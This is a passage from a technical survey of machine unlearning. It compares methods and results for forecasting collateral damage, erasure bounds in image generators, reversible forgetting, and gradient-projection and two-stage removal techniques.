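The estimated damage depends heavily on the measure used. In other subject areas, perplexity more than doubled, but accuracy fell by only about 3 points. On the forget set, perplexity rose fivefold, but accuracy fell by just 9 points, so the model could still answer many of the questions.

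For the forecast, Su and colleagues divided damage by the amount of forgetting:

ρ = log(perplexity ratio on the evaluated passages) / log(perplexity ratio on the forget set).

A value of 0 means no collateral damage, and a value of 1 means that the evaluated passages were damaged as much as the forget set. The ratios in the table give values of about 0.78 for the same subject area and 0.52 for other areas. Dividing by the amount of forgetting removes much of the effect of the correction's size, so forecasting this value mainly requires estimating overlap. Forecasting the absolute damage also requires estimating how strongly the method will act, which varies widely. Gradient ascent raised perplexity on the forget set almost 13-fold in Qwen, while NPO and UNDIAL raised it by at most 65 per cent in either model.

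The forecasting models, which Su and colleagues call auditors, use 80 features of the text, such as passage length, vocabulary and the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets. They use no gradients or results from the planned unlearning run. Su and colleagues first tested them on nine subject areas, leaving out each area in turn, training on the other eight and predicting the one left out. They kept a tenth area for a final test.

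The next table shows the results in both tests for the type of auditor that did best in the first. R² is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the average.

| Language model and method | R² in the first test | R² on the tenth area |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 |
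| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The forecasts for UNDIAL remained accurate on the tenth subject area, while those for gradient ascent became much less accurate. Other types of auditor sometimes did better there, but a developer would not know in advance which one to choose. Testing on a single subject area also cannot show how accuracy varies across new subjects.

The distance between average embeddings was the strongest single feature, and damage was lower at greater distances. To see how much this feature mattered, Su and colleagues built a simpler auditor for Llama that used only the relation between the average embeddings. They compared the predicted and actual order of damage by rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match exactly.

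| Method | Average embeddings only | All text features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| UNDIAL | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Embedding distance was enough for UNDIAL, but features such as length and vocabulary improved the forecasts for the other two. Elsewhere in the paper, Su and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on both language models, which do not match the 0.59 here. The comparison between the two auditors is therefore more informative than either one's exact score.

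### Predicting what remains after unlearning

A forecast can also concern the forget set itself. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* predicts whether a model will still answer a question about knowledge that it was meant to forget. Its most useful feature counts the entities in a prompt, such as characters or places, giving less weight to those further from the main ones in a graph of entities that appear together:

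score = Σ (mentions of the entity) × 0.85^(steps to the nearest main entity).

A question about Harry Potter that names one main character and one character two steps away, for example, scores 1 + 0.72, or 1.72.

The paper combines such features with the unlearning method, the model's size, the subject and the style of the prompt. It tests the forecast on prompts whose underlying questions were not in the training set. The best version, a random forest, had an AUC of 0.834, compared with 0.799 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that the forecast ranks a randomly chosen question the model answers correctly above a randomly chosen one it doesn't, so 0.5 is chance.

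A third of the answers behind this result came from models before unlearning, and the forecast could use the difference between original and unlearned models. The result therefore does not show how well connections between facts predict leaks on their own. Forecasts also transferred only partly between the two subjects, Harry Potter and United States senators.

The outcome also differs from collateral damage, because a correct answer here means the removal has failed. A developer could have both problems at once, and forecasting one does not replace forecasting the other.

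### Cost and accuracy

The available signals differ in cost, accuracy and how directly researchers have tested them on unlearning:

| Signal | Computation needed | Reported accuracy | What the test measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-embedding distance | One pass through a small text encoder | Rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.60 | Collateral damage from unlearning | Su and colleagues |
| Hidden-state similarity, without training | One pass through the language model | F1 of 59 to 70 for last-layer training, 13 to 43 for all weights | Forgetting in fine-tuning | Jin and Ren |
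| Gradient similarity | A forward and a backward pass for each fact | Correlation of up to 0.85 for wanted changes, none significant for unwanted ones | Knowledge editing | Qin and colleagues |
| Shared sentence form | A comparison of sentence structure | Largest drop among the groups tested | Collateral damage from unlearning | Chang and Lee |

These figures measure different outcomes on different scales, so they do not show that gradient similarity is more accurate than text distance. A direct comparison would use all four signals to predict damage from the same unlearning runs.

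Gradient similarity is the measure closest to the theory, but it requires the most storage. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full gradient for each fact contains 7 billion numbers, or about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. Embeddings are far smaller (384 numbers per passage in Su and colleagues' experiments), and a developer can reuse them for different language models.

Forecasting damage from text features takes little compute only after the auditor has learned from earlier removals. Su and colleagues needed 100 unlearning runs for each combination of language model and method, which produced about 1.5 terabytes of saved models. That much compute and storage makes sense for a company that expects many removal requests for the same model. For a single request, it would take less compute to run the removal once and test the closest neighbours by both subject and sentence form.

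## Limits on removing knowledge without damage

A forecast can help a developer choose between removal methods, but every method may cause some damage. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, derived a lower limit on this damage for text-to-image generators. Suppose a generator must stop drawing horses but still draw donkeys. According to their theorem, the more the two concepts overlap in the generator's activations, the more removing horses must disturb the activations for donkeys.

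### The lower bound

The generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many small steps. For each prompt, Wang and colleagues record the activations at one layer and one step and average them into a single vector. They define a concept's activation region as the set of these vectors for all prompts whose images show the concept, then widen each region to include every point within a distance ρ of it.

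The overlap coefficient κ is the share of the target's region, by volume, that also lies in the region of some other concept. If 80 per cent of the horse region is also in the regions of donkeys, ponies or anything else, κ is 0.8. Two more quantities describe the result of a removal:

- Robust erasure has a level ε, an upper limit on the probability that the edited model draws the target. The limit must hold for every prompt, including ones such as "a jockey at the racetrack" that imply a horse without naming it.
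- The preservation error γ is an upper limit on how far the activations move, on average, for prompts about other concepts.

The proof assumes that generation is smooth. When the activations move by some distance, the probability of drawing the target changes by at most L times that distance. It also assumes that erasure moves every activation in the target's region by at least some minimum, Δ. The bound then follows in four steps:

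1. Before the removal, a prompt in the target's region produces the target with probability 1. Afterwards the probability is at most ε, so it has fallen by at least 1 − ε.
2. By smoothness, a fall of that size requires a movement of at least (1 − ε)/L, which gives a value for Δ.
3. A share κ of the prompts about other concepts lies in the overlap, so their activations move at least as far.
4. The remaining prompts may not move at all, so the average movement is at least κ times (1 − ε)/L.

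In symbols,

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

If ε is 0.05 and L is 0.174 (Wang and colleagues' estimate), the bound is 1.5 when κ is 0.27 and 4.9 when κ is 0.89. Doubling κ doubles the bound. If κ is above zero, no method can erase the target perfectly and leave all other activations unchanged.

### Gaps in the proof

Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument. It depends on the share of the other concepts' prompts that fall in the overlap, but κ is a share of the target's region. Wang and colleagues simply assume that the share of prompts is at least as large as κ. Of the 65 concepts in their experiments, horse has seven close neighbours, and they describe its overlap with the rest as negligible. Even if every prompt about those seven neighbours fell in the overlap, the share would be 7 of the 64 other concepts, or about 0.11, while κ for horse is 0.81. The bound would then be about seven times lower.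 Averaging over the neighbours alone would bring the two shares closer, but they could still differ.

The step also assumes that a donkey prompt in the overlap has to move as far as a horse prompt. But robust erasure places no requirement on a prompt that already produces a donkey and no horse. If such a prompt lies within ρ of a horse prompt, the probability of a horse drops from 1 to 0 over that distance, so L must be at least 1/ρ. The horse prompt then needs to move at most ρ, and the donkey prompt may not have to move at all. The argument works better for a prompt such as "a mare in a field", because a picture of a mare is also a picture of a horse.

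A third gap is that γ measures how far the activations move, not how much damage results. Smoothness limits how much the output can change when the activations move a given distance, but a large movement need not change the output. A generator retrained from scratch without horses would have very different activations from the original, so its γ would be large even if it drew donkeys perfectly. The bound therefore does not rule out a model that represents the two concepts separately, since κ describes only the model the developer starts with. The language models that Wybitul and colleagues trained to separate biology from other topics were damaged less.

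*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) defines a hardness score that a developer can calculate before unlearning. The score is also written κ but is unrelated to region volumes. When it is above a threshold, any small update that improves forgetting must lower performance on the retained data. In the extreme case, the forget set and the retain set are identical. Because the score concerns only small updates, it does not rule out a larger change that reorganises the model and avoids this loss.

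### Tests of the assumptions

To estimate L, Wang and colleagues changed the prompts for ten concepts by swapping in a synonym, a new scene, a related concept or an unrelated one. They compared how far the activations moved with how much the probability of the original concept changed. No pair exceeded a ratio of 0.174. This result gives only limited support for smoothness, because the estimate of L comes from the same pairs. The pairs also compare prompts within the original model, while the proof compares the original model with the edited one. If the true L were twice as large, the bound would be half as high.

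In tests of six methods that removed "horse", horse prompts moved by an average of about 6 to 16, depending on the method. The formula requires at least 5.5 when ε is 0.05. One method, TRUST, which fine-tunes only the neurons linked to the target, moved horse prompts by 15.8, related animals by 8.8, and castles and cars by 3.1. The change spread mainly to related concepts, since all six methods moved the related animals more than the unrelated concepts. However, these are averages, and the assumption concerns every horse prompt.

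Wang and colleagues estimated κ from samples because they could not compute the volume of a region with hundreds of dimensions. They used 50 prompts per concept and counted the target's samples that lay within a set distance of a neighbour's sample. That distance was the median distance between two samples of the target. The order of the concepts was similar across six layers and three generation steps, but the values differed. The estimate for castle was 0.77 at step 10, 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40. They also report that castle's estimate stays at 0.27 when only one neighbour is included, which looks inconsistent with each of its six neighbours covering at most 12 per cent of castle's samples.

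The most direct test of the formula used STEREO, a method that trains the generator to resist prompts designed to bring the target back. Removing "castle" moved the activations for neighbouring concepts by 75.9 on average, and removing "dog" moved them by 257.0. Wang and colleagues used these movements in the formula to solve for L and got values between 0.0032 and 0.0035 for all five targets. The formula predicts a nearly constant L. However, they took κ from one layer and the movements from another. With their κ estimates for the layer where they measured the movements, L ranges from 0.0015 for cat to 0.0050 for castle, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

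### Thirteen methods compared

The experiments on finished images do not depend on the proof. Wang and colleagues applied thirteen methods to Stable Diffusion v1.4, a widely used image generator, and used an automatic classifier to sort the resulting images into the 65 concepts. Neighbour preservation is the share of prompts about neighbouring concepts that still give the right image, relative to the original model. The table shows percentages averaged over five targets.

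| Method | Direct prompts that no longer give the target | Indirect prompts that still give it | Neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 58.7 | 100 |
| UCE (edits weights with a formula) | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT (alters the encoded prompt) | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| AdvUnlearn (trains against recovery prompts) | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| SLD (steers each generation step) | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
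| STEREO (trains against recovery prompts) | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

No method averaged both above 90 per cent for erasure on direct prompts and above 80 per cent for neighbour preservation. TRUST came closest, with 94.2 and 76.4 per cent. These results are consistent with a trade-off between erasure and preservation, but they do not show that each method does as little damage as possible for its level of erasure. SLD left fewer indirect routes to the target than STEREO and preserved three times as much of the neighbouring material, so most of STEREO's damage was avoidable.

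The results for each target show how damage varied with κ:

| Target | κ | Neighbours | Preservation, STEREO | Preservation, SEOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | Fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral | 31.96 | 98.21 |
| Cat | 0.77 | Kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 27.60 | 81.99 |
| Horse | 0.81 | Pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule | 14.71 | 97.06 |
| Bear | 0.82 | Grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub | 13.75 | 64.14 |
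| Dog | 0.89 | Puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | 1.81 | 84.20 |

STEREO's preservation falls steadily as κ rises. Wang and colleagues later added five targets (snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car), and across all ten, the rank correlation between κ and STEREO's preservation is about −0.8. SEOT shows no steady fall. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how little SEOT moves the activations, which also leaves the target easier to recover.

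All five of the neighbours tested for dog are themselves dogs, and a model that never draws a dog cannot draw a labrador, so the definition of robust erasure mostly requires STEREO's low score of 1.81. Castle's neighbours are mainly other kinds of building, which a generator could still draw without castles. Some of the fall from 31.96 for castle to 1.81 for dog therefore reflects this difference in neighbours. Donkeys and zebras are a fairer test of collateral damage, and STEREO visibly degraded both when it removed horses.

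Snake is the opposite case, with a κ of only 0.37 even though its neighbours, such as cobras and pythons, are all snakes. A fine-tuning method called ESD stopped 97.9 per cent of direct prompts from producing a snake and kept 81.3 per cent of neighbour performance, one of only three results to pass both thresholds. But because cobras and pythons are snakes, a model that still draws them has not stopped drawing snakes. Indirect prompts produced a snake 6.8 per cent of the time, compared with 6.0 per cent before the removal, so ESD had mostly changed how the model responded to the word "snake".

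### Low damage from shallow removal

A removal may cause little damage because it changes little inside the model. If an update alters only the readout for the forgotten answer, the shared features stay in place and the model can still perform neighbouring tasks. Rinberg and colleagues suspected that removal in language models was narrowly suppressing particular wordings, which would have a similar effect.

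In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) looked for this in image classifiers that had unlearned a whole class. They froze each network's features and trained a new linear readout on images from all classes, including the forgotten one. This resembles the test Ramasesh and colleagues used for ordinary forgetting. The table shows accuracy on one forgotten class.

| Model | CIFAR-10, original readout | CIFAR-10, new readout | CIFAR-100, original readout | CIFAR-100, new readout |
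|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 94.0% | 94.0% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Random labels | 0% | 92.5% | 0% | 79.0% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.8% | 0.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0% | 67.1% | 0% | 67.2% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 77.4% | 0% | 85.2% |

Unlearning with random labels reduced accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to zero within the first few training iterations, while the accuracy of a newly trained readout hardly changed. Gao and colleagues then repeated the unlearning with every layer frozen except the last. Accuracy on the forgotten class was again zero, and accuracy on the retained classes was 93.4 per cent, slightly higher than the 92.9 per cent from training the whole network. They also proved that, in an idealised network whose classes have equally separated features, gradient ascent can succeed by turning the forgotten class's readout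 away from that class's features.

The retrained network in the last row of the table is a control. It never trained on the class but still reached 77.4 or 85.2 per cent with a new readout, because features learned from other images are enough to tell the class apart. A high score with a new readout therefore does not prove that removal was shallow. On CIFAR-10, random labels left the score 15 points above the retrained network's, which suggests that some influence of the forgotten images remained. On CIFAR-100, the score was below the retrained network's, so the test gives no such evidence.

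As a remedy, Gao and colleagues tied each class's readout to the average of its features, so that unlearning could not change one without the other. Combined with UNSIR, an existing method, this lowered the new-readout score on CIFAR-10 to 31.2 per cent and kept accuracy on the retained classes at 91.8 per cent. The retrained network's new-readout score was much higher, at 77.4 per cent, so the combination removes more than the influence of the deleted images. It may still suit a developer who wants to suppress an ability.

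Larger networks show both shallow removal and general damage. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) removed 100 randomly chosen classes from a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Pseudo-labelling, which trains the network to give each forgotten image its most likely retained label, cut accuracy on the forgotten classes from 79 to 1 per cent and left accuracy on the retained classes at 79.5 per cent. Gradient ascent cut accuracy on the forgotten classes to 1.5 per cent, but accuracy on the retained classes fell to 11.4 per cent.

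After every unlearning method tested, the network's features were more similar to the original network's than to the retrained one's. This is partly expected, because an unlearned network starts from the original weights, while the retrained one starts from scratch and would learn somewhat different features even from identical data. Comparing two networks trained on the same data from different random seeds would show how much of the difference comes from chance.

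### Reversible forgetting in language models

If a removal leaves the useful features in place, further training may quickly reconnect them to the old answers. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call forgetting reversible when brief training restores performance to about its original level. They applied six removal methods to two language models, either once or in a long series of requests, and then briefly trained the models. The table shows the results for Yi-6B after 100 requests with random labels at two learning rates (the step size in training).

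| Stage | Accuracy on the forget set | Accuracy on the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% | 65.5% |
| After removal, lower learning rate | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| After further training | 80.8% | 65.3% |
| After removal, higher learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| After further training | 4.3% | 2.8% |

Accuracy was almost the same after the two removals, but only one removal was reversible. At the lower learning rate, the internal features kept most of their structure. At the higher rate, features in many layers changed so much that brief training could not repair them. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that a small change near the output can alter every answer and still be easy to undo, while large changes across many layers compound one another.

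In this study, the permanent forgetting was a failure of the whole model. The study reserves the term "irreversible forgetting" for permanent loss confined to the forget set, which it presents as a goal for future methods. Reversible forgetting did little damage. After a single unlearning request at a low learning rate, most methods lowered accuracy on retained data by only a few points, and brief training restored the forgotten answers.

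Recovery through training on the forget set is weak evidence by itself that the knowledge had survived, because that training teaches the same material again. A better test is to compare how much training the model needs with how much a model that never had the knowledge would need, as Shilov and colleagues did for biology. Xu and colleagues provide other evidence of survival, since the internal features returned to their earlier structure about equally well when the further training used retained or unrelated text.

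A method that does no damage to related knowledge may be precise, or it may have left nearly all of the target knowledge in the model. Damage scores therefore need to be reported with a measure of how thoroughly the target knowledge was removed.

### When wanted and unwanted abilities share facts

Deep removal has a different limit when a harmful ability and a useful one depend on the same knowledge. Suppose one useful ability needs fact A, another needs fact B, and a harmful ability needs both. Removing either fact disables a useful ability. Keeping both lets a capable model work out the harmful combination, even if the developer has removed every text that states it. Storing A and B in separate weights would not help, because the useful abilities would still need the same facts as the harmful one.

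Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that this makes unlearning much less suitable for controlling abilities than for deleting data. For example, a model might rebuild a deleted chemical synthesis route from ordinary chemistry, or find a different route to a harmful substance. They regard privacy requests as the most promising use because the target is a specific set of data, not everything a model could infer. Cooper and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, question whether anyone can cleanly target a whole field such as synthetic biology. They add that a user can supply the missing information in the prompt, and a model that still reasons well may then answer as though nothing had been removed.

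Both papers rely on argument and do not measure how often such reconstruction happens. How likely it is depends on the model, since a weak model may fail to combine facts that a strong one combines easily. A removal that works on today's model may therefore fail on a more capable successor with the same gaps in its knowledge.

### Unavoidable and incidental overlap

Some overlap follows from the subject matter, so every competent model will have it. For example, a Labrador is a dog, and safe and unsafe uses of a chemical depend on the same reactions. Other overlap is incidental, as when one model uses the same features for things that another represents separately. In the small networks that Holton and colleagues studied, the size of the starting weights alone determined whether two tasks shared almost all their features or almost none.

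The castle estimates suggest that incidental overlap also occurs in image generators. κ for castle is 0.27 on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 0.72 on SDXL, a later version, although the concept is the same. Some of the difference may come from the choice of layer, since estimates within v1.4 alone range from 0 to 0.39. In either case, κ is not a fixed property of the concept.

When the request is to remove data, retraining without that data can distinguish the two kinds of damage. Kim and colleagues used the features of their ImageNet networks to identify bird species in a separate collection of photographs. Accuracy was 43.4 per cent with the original network and 36.9 per cent with the one retrained without the 100 classes, so correct removal lowered it by 6.5 points. Any further loss would be incidental, and a better method could in principle avoid it. Pseudo-labelling kept accuracy at 43.3 per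 cent, which means that the network kept an ability it would not have learned from the remaining data.

The damage from removing knowledge also depends on how the model acquired it. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) considers knowledge that a developer added by fine-tuning. Subtracting the fine-tuning update restores the earlier model, which never had the knowledge, so removal does no damage relative to that model. It also deletes anything useful from the same fine-tuning. For knowledge from the original training, no earlier model has the other abilities but lacks the target knowledge. The paper proves that removal must then cause at least some minimum loss of other abilities, although the proof assumes a link between the required change in weights and that loss. Benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore make removal look easier than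 it is for knowledge from pretraining.

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* proves that a method using only the trained model and the forget set cannot, in general, produce a model that is both close to a retrained one and useful. This limit does not depend on overlap. A model that has memorised its whole training set is an exception, because the method can recover the retained data from it.

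## Restricting the direction and location of the removal update

Developers can reduce incidental damage by restricting the direction in which an update moves the weights, or by limiting the update to parts of the network that matter less to the knowledge they want to keep.

### Gradient projection

The first approach comes from continual learning, in which a network learns tasks in sequence. Gradient episodic memory (GEM), which David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato introduced in 2017, stores some examples from each old task. Before each step on a new task, it computes the inner product of the new loss gradient with the loss gradient on each old task's stored examples. If any inner product is negative, GEM replaces the new gradient with the closest vector that has no negative inner product with the old tasks' gradients. Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), which Mehrdad Farajtabar and colleagues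 published in 2020, instead stores the gradients of the network's outputs on old-task examples and makes every new update perpendicular to all of them.

In unlearning, the forget objective takes the place of the new task. If g_f is its gradient and g_r is the gradient to protect, the projected gradient is

g_f − [(g_f · g_r) / (g_r · g_r)] g_r.

The formula subtracts the component of g_f along g_r. The rest is perpendicular to g_r, so a small step along it leaves the retained loss or output unchanged to first order.

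In the animal network, the earlier step to remove the penguin moved the weights from (1, −1, 1) along (1, 1, 0), which also raised the sparrow's output. The gradient of the sparrow's output is (1, 0, 0). Subtracting the step's component along this gradient leaves (0, 1, 0), so only the swimming weight changes and the sparrow's output stays at 1. Repeated steps approach (1, 0, 1), the weights of the retrained network.

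Projection slows removal. If φ is the angle between g_f and g_r, the projected gradient is sin φ times as long as g_f. It also differs in direction from g_f, which adds a second factor of sin φ, so first-order progress on forgetting falls to sin²φ of its former size. A longer step can make up for this, but the damage from curvature grows with the square of the step's length.

| Cosine between g_f and g_r | Forgetting progress that remains | Step length needed for full progress |
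|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 1.01 times |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.15 times |
| 0.9 | 19% | 2.3 times |
| 0.99 | 2% | 7.1 times |

With several protected gradients, φ is the angle between g_f and the space they span, so protecting more examples can reduce the progress further but never increase it. For example, ten perpendicular gradients that each have a cosine of 0.3 with g_f leave 10 per cent of the progress. If g_f lies in the protected space, the update makes no progress.

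### Loss gradients and output gradients

The choice of g_r determines what the projection protects. Doan and colleagues compare GEM, whose loss gradients shrink along with the residuals, with OGD, whose output gradients do not.

When a method averages loss gradients over many examples before projecting, the well-learned examples hardly affect the average because their gradients are short. A short gradient used alone works as well as a long one, since the projection depends only on direction. Suppose two retained examples have perpendicular output gradients of equal length, with residuals of 0.01 and 0.5. Their average loss gradient points almost entirely along the second example's output gradient, so the projection barely changes an update that harms only the first example.

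If the residual is zero, as it is for the sparrow before the penguin's removal, there is no direction to subtract, so the first step is unprotected. With a step size of 0.25, that step raises the sparrow's output to 1.25. Projection can then prevent further damage but does not undo this increase.

Output gradients need more storage because each example has a separate gradient for every possible answer. Doan and colleagues reduce the storage by keeping only the top principal components of the old gradients.

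### Drift during a long removal

A perpendicular step can still do damage through the curvature term in the second-order expansion. Suppose a retained output equals a + ½b², and the weights a and b both start at 0. The output's gradient is then (1, 0), so projection allows any movement along b. Moving b to 1 in a single step raises the output by 0.5. If we instead take ten steps of 0.1 and recalculate the gradient before each one, the output rises by only 0.05, because the projected steps also lower a, which offsets most of the rise from b. If we keep using the original gradient, the output rises by 0.5 however small the steps are.

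Stored gradients therefore become less reliable as the weights change, while recalculating them takes extra computation. Neither option protects a neighbour whose gradient lies outside the protected space. Protecting other examples can even increase the damage to that neighbour, as in the earlier two-weight example.

### Projection in language models

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, add projection to existing methods for language models. They divide the forget gradient into a tangential part, which lies in the space spanned by the gradients of retained examples, and a perpendicular part. The length of the tangential part is their measure of entanglement. Their update removes it and adds a step that lowers the retain loss:

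change in weights = −ρ (g_⊥ + βg_r).

Here g_⊥ is the perpendicular part, ρ is the step size and β sets the strength of the retain step. If the curvature is at most K, the change in retain loss is at most

−ρβ‖g_r‖² + ½Kρ²(‖g_⊥‖² + β²‖g_r‖²).

The first term is never positive, so a small enough step lowers the retain loss whenever β is positive and g_r is nonzero. If β = 0, the loss may rise, but by at most an amount proportional to ρ².

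The practical algorithm does not fully meet the conditions of this guarantee. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, multiplies each weight's gradient by a separate factor. Zhou and colleagues apply these factors before they project, which makes the final step perpendicular to the scaled retain gradient but not necessarily to the original one. For example, if g_r is (1, 1), g_f is (1, 0) and Adam's factors are 1 and 2, we calculate that the projected step, ignoring momentum, is proportional to (0.8, −0.4). Its inner product with g_r is 0.4, compared with 1 without projection, so projection reduces the first-order effect on the retain loss but does not eliminate it.

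The protected directions come from a loss that measures how far the model's predictions on a small batch of retained text have moved from the original ones. The gradient of this loss is zero at the start, so it has the same weakness as the sparrow's loss gradient. The algorithm also restores some of the tangential part where the forget and retain gradients have opposite signs. Those components raise the retain loss according to the one-step formula, although the paper describes them as helpful.

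The experimental results are still mostly favourable. Zhou and colleagues added projection to eight unlearning methods on TOFU, using three sizes of model and of forget set. They measured extraction strength, which is high when a model can complete an answer from a short beginning. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model after forgetting 10 per cent of the fictitious authors. Before unlearning, its extraction strength was 0.87 on the retain set and 0.89 on the forget set.

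| Method | Retain set, without → with projection | Forget set, without → with projection |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.35 → 0.79 | 0.04 → 0.04 |
| SimNPO (a simplified form of NPO) | 0.57 → 0.62 | 0.20 → 0.12 |
| NPO | 0.14 → 0.19 | 0.06 → 0.07 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.64 → 0.64 | 0.03 → 0.03 |

Projection improved extraction strength on the retain set in 66 of the 72 combinations. Forgetting improved in 38, stayed the same in 13 and got worse in 21. In 29 combinations, none of the four measures (the other two were privacy and general usefulness) got worse.

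Projection cannot increase the first-order progress of a single forget step of fixed size, so the stronger forgetting with SimNPO probably comes from other effects over the course of training, perhaps including Adam's rescaling of the shorter gradients. In a test on a smaller model, protecting one direction for each group of weights gave almost the same results as protecting 32.

On the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, projection sometimes preserved general ability by removing less of the hazardous knowledge. Weighted gradient ascent alone lowered accuracy on these questions from 44.5 to 24.6 per cent, about the level of guessing, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.5 to 25.5 per cent. Adding projection kept MMLU accuracy at 55.0 per cent but left accuracy on the hazardous questions at 38.2 per cent.

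### Removing first and repairing afterwards

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, instead use projection to protect the forgetting. They divide the retain set into adjacent examples, which are closely related to the forget set, and remote ones. The first stage raises the loss on the forget set while keeping the loss on the remote examples near its starting value. The second stage repairs the damage to the adjacent examples.

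The first stage minimises an augmented Lagrangian, an objective that adjusts the strength of its own constraint:

−L_f + λd + ½μd².

L_f is the forget loss, and d is the remote loss minus its starting value. After each step, λ changes by μd. With μ at 10, a remote loss 0.02 above its starting value raises λ by 0.2, which gives the constraint more weight in the next step. This avoids choosing a fixed balance between forgetting and retention.

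In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues took a network that sorted CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 broad categories and removed aquarium fish from its "fish" category. The other four kinds of fish formed the adjacent set. After the first stage, the network classified none of the aquarium fish as fish and almost all remote images correctly, but its accuracy on the other fish was only 0.1 per cent.

The second stage trains on the adjacent images, with their gradient projected to be perpendicular to the gradients of the average forget loss and the average remote loss. This kept the average forget loss steady, but accuracy on the forget set rose. For example, if two forgotten images each have a loss of 5, this stage may lower one loss to 0.1 and raise the other to 9.9. The average is still 5, but the network now classifies the first image correctly.

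To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues also constrain the distribution of losses using the Wasserstein-2 distance. For two equally long lists of losses, it sorts both and takes the square root of the average squared difference between matching entries. In the example with two images, the distance is 4.9. The protected forget loss becomes

(1 − α) × (average forget loss) + α × (Wasserstein-2 distance)²,

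with α set to 0.5. They proved that if this quantity stays constant and every forgotten image has a loss of at least m after the first stage, accuracy on the forget set is at most 1/(m − log n)², where n is the number of categories. With 20 categories, the limit is 2 per cent for m = 10 but 25 per cent for m = 5.

Cheng and colleagues compared their method with nine others, including the following:

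| Method | Forgotten images | Other fish in the training data | New images of the other fish | New images from other categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 100.0% | 100.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Retrained network | 38.4% | 100.0% | 83.9% | 83.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 76.7% | 99.5% | 77.8% | 83.9% |
| SalUn | 3.2% | 52.3% | 34.9% | 71.8% |
| GDR (adjusts conflicting gradients) | 4.9% | 31.9% | 22.3% | 79.9% |
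| DELETE (uses the original model as a teacher) | 0.0% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 82.1% |
| Two-stage method | 0.0% | 98.2% | 78.2% | 81.1% |

The two-stage method completely suppressed the forgotten images and was highly accurate on the other fish, but some of its advantage comes from a stage of training on those fish. When Cheng and colleagues instead constrained the loss on all retained images in the first stage, accuracy after that stage alone was 7.1 per cent on the forgotten images and 72.8 per cent on new images of the other fish. The second stage therefore helps, but by less than the comparison with DELETE suggests.

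For data removal, the target would be the retrained network's 38.4 per cent on the forgotten images. Without the Wasserstein-2 term, the two-stage method scored 18.9 per cent on those images and 87.0 per cent on new images of the other fish, both closer to the retrained network's scores than with the term. Cheng and colleagues aim for suppression, and the term works as intended for that.

The method also did well at removing dogs from a category of mammals in Tiny-ImageNet. Accuracy was zero on the forgotten images and 91.3 per cent on new images of other mammals, compared with 82.0 per cent for SCRUB. On the fish task with a vision transformer, however, SCRUB was almost as good. Its accuracy was 1.9 per cent on the forgotten images and within 0.1 points of the method's on new images of other fish.

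In a language test, a network was trained to label toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal, and the effect of those wrong labels was then removed. The network still labelled 12.0 per cent of the toxic sentences as normal, compared with 20.5 per cent for GDR. Its accuracy on new harmless sentences about the same group fell from 95.5 per cent before the removal to 85.9 per cent after it.

### Choosing which weights to change

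A removal can also leave most of the network fixed. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues score each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss and taking the absolute value. They select the highest-scoring neurons until these contain 30 per cent of all the weights. They then reset the weights in those neurons to random values and retrain only those weights on the retain set.

An existing method scores each weight using only the forget set, so it may reset weights that also matter for the retained images. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues also score each weight on the retain set, then subtract or divide the two scores. Suppose one weight scores 0.9 on the forget set and 0.5 on the retain set, and another scores 0.02 and 0.001. Subtraction ranks the first weight higher, at 0.4 against 0.019, but division ranks the second higher, at 20 against 1.8, even though that weight hardly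 matters to either set.

They tested the existing method and ten variants of their own on one random forget set from CIFAR-10. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy was below that of the retrained network. A negative number means that accuracy was higher.

| Score | Forget set | Nearest retained neighbours | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set only | 2.70 | 0.31 | 2.58 |
| Subtraction, using a sample of the retain set | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
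| Division, using the same sample | −3.86 | 0.02 | −1.16 |

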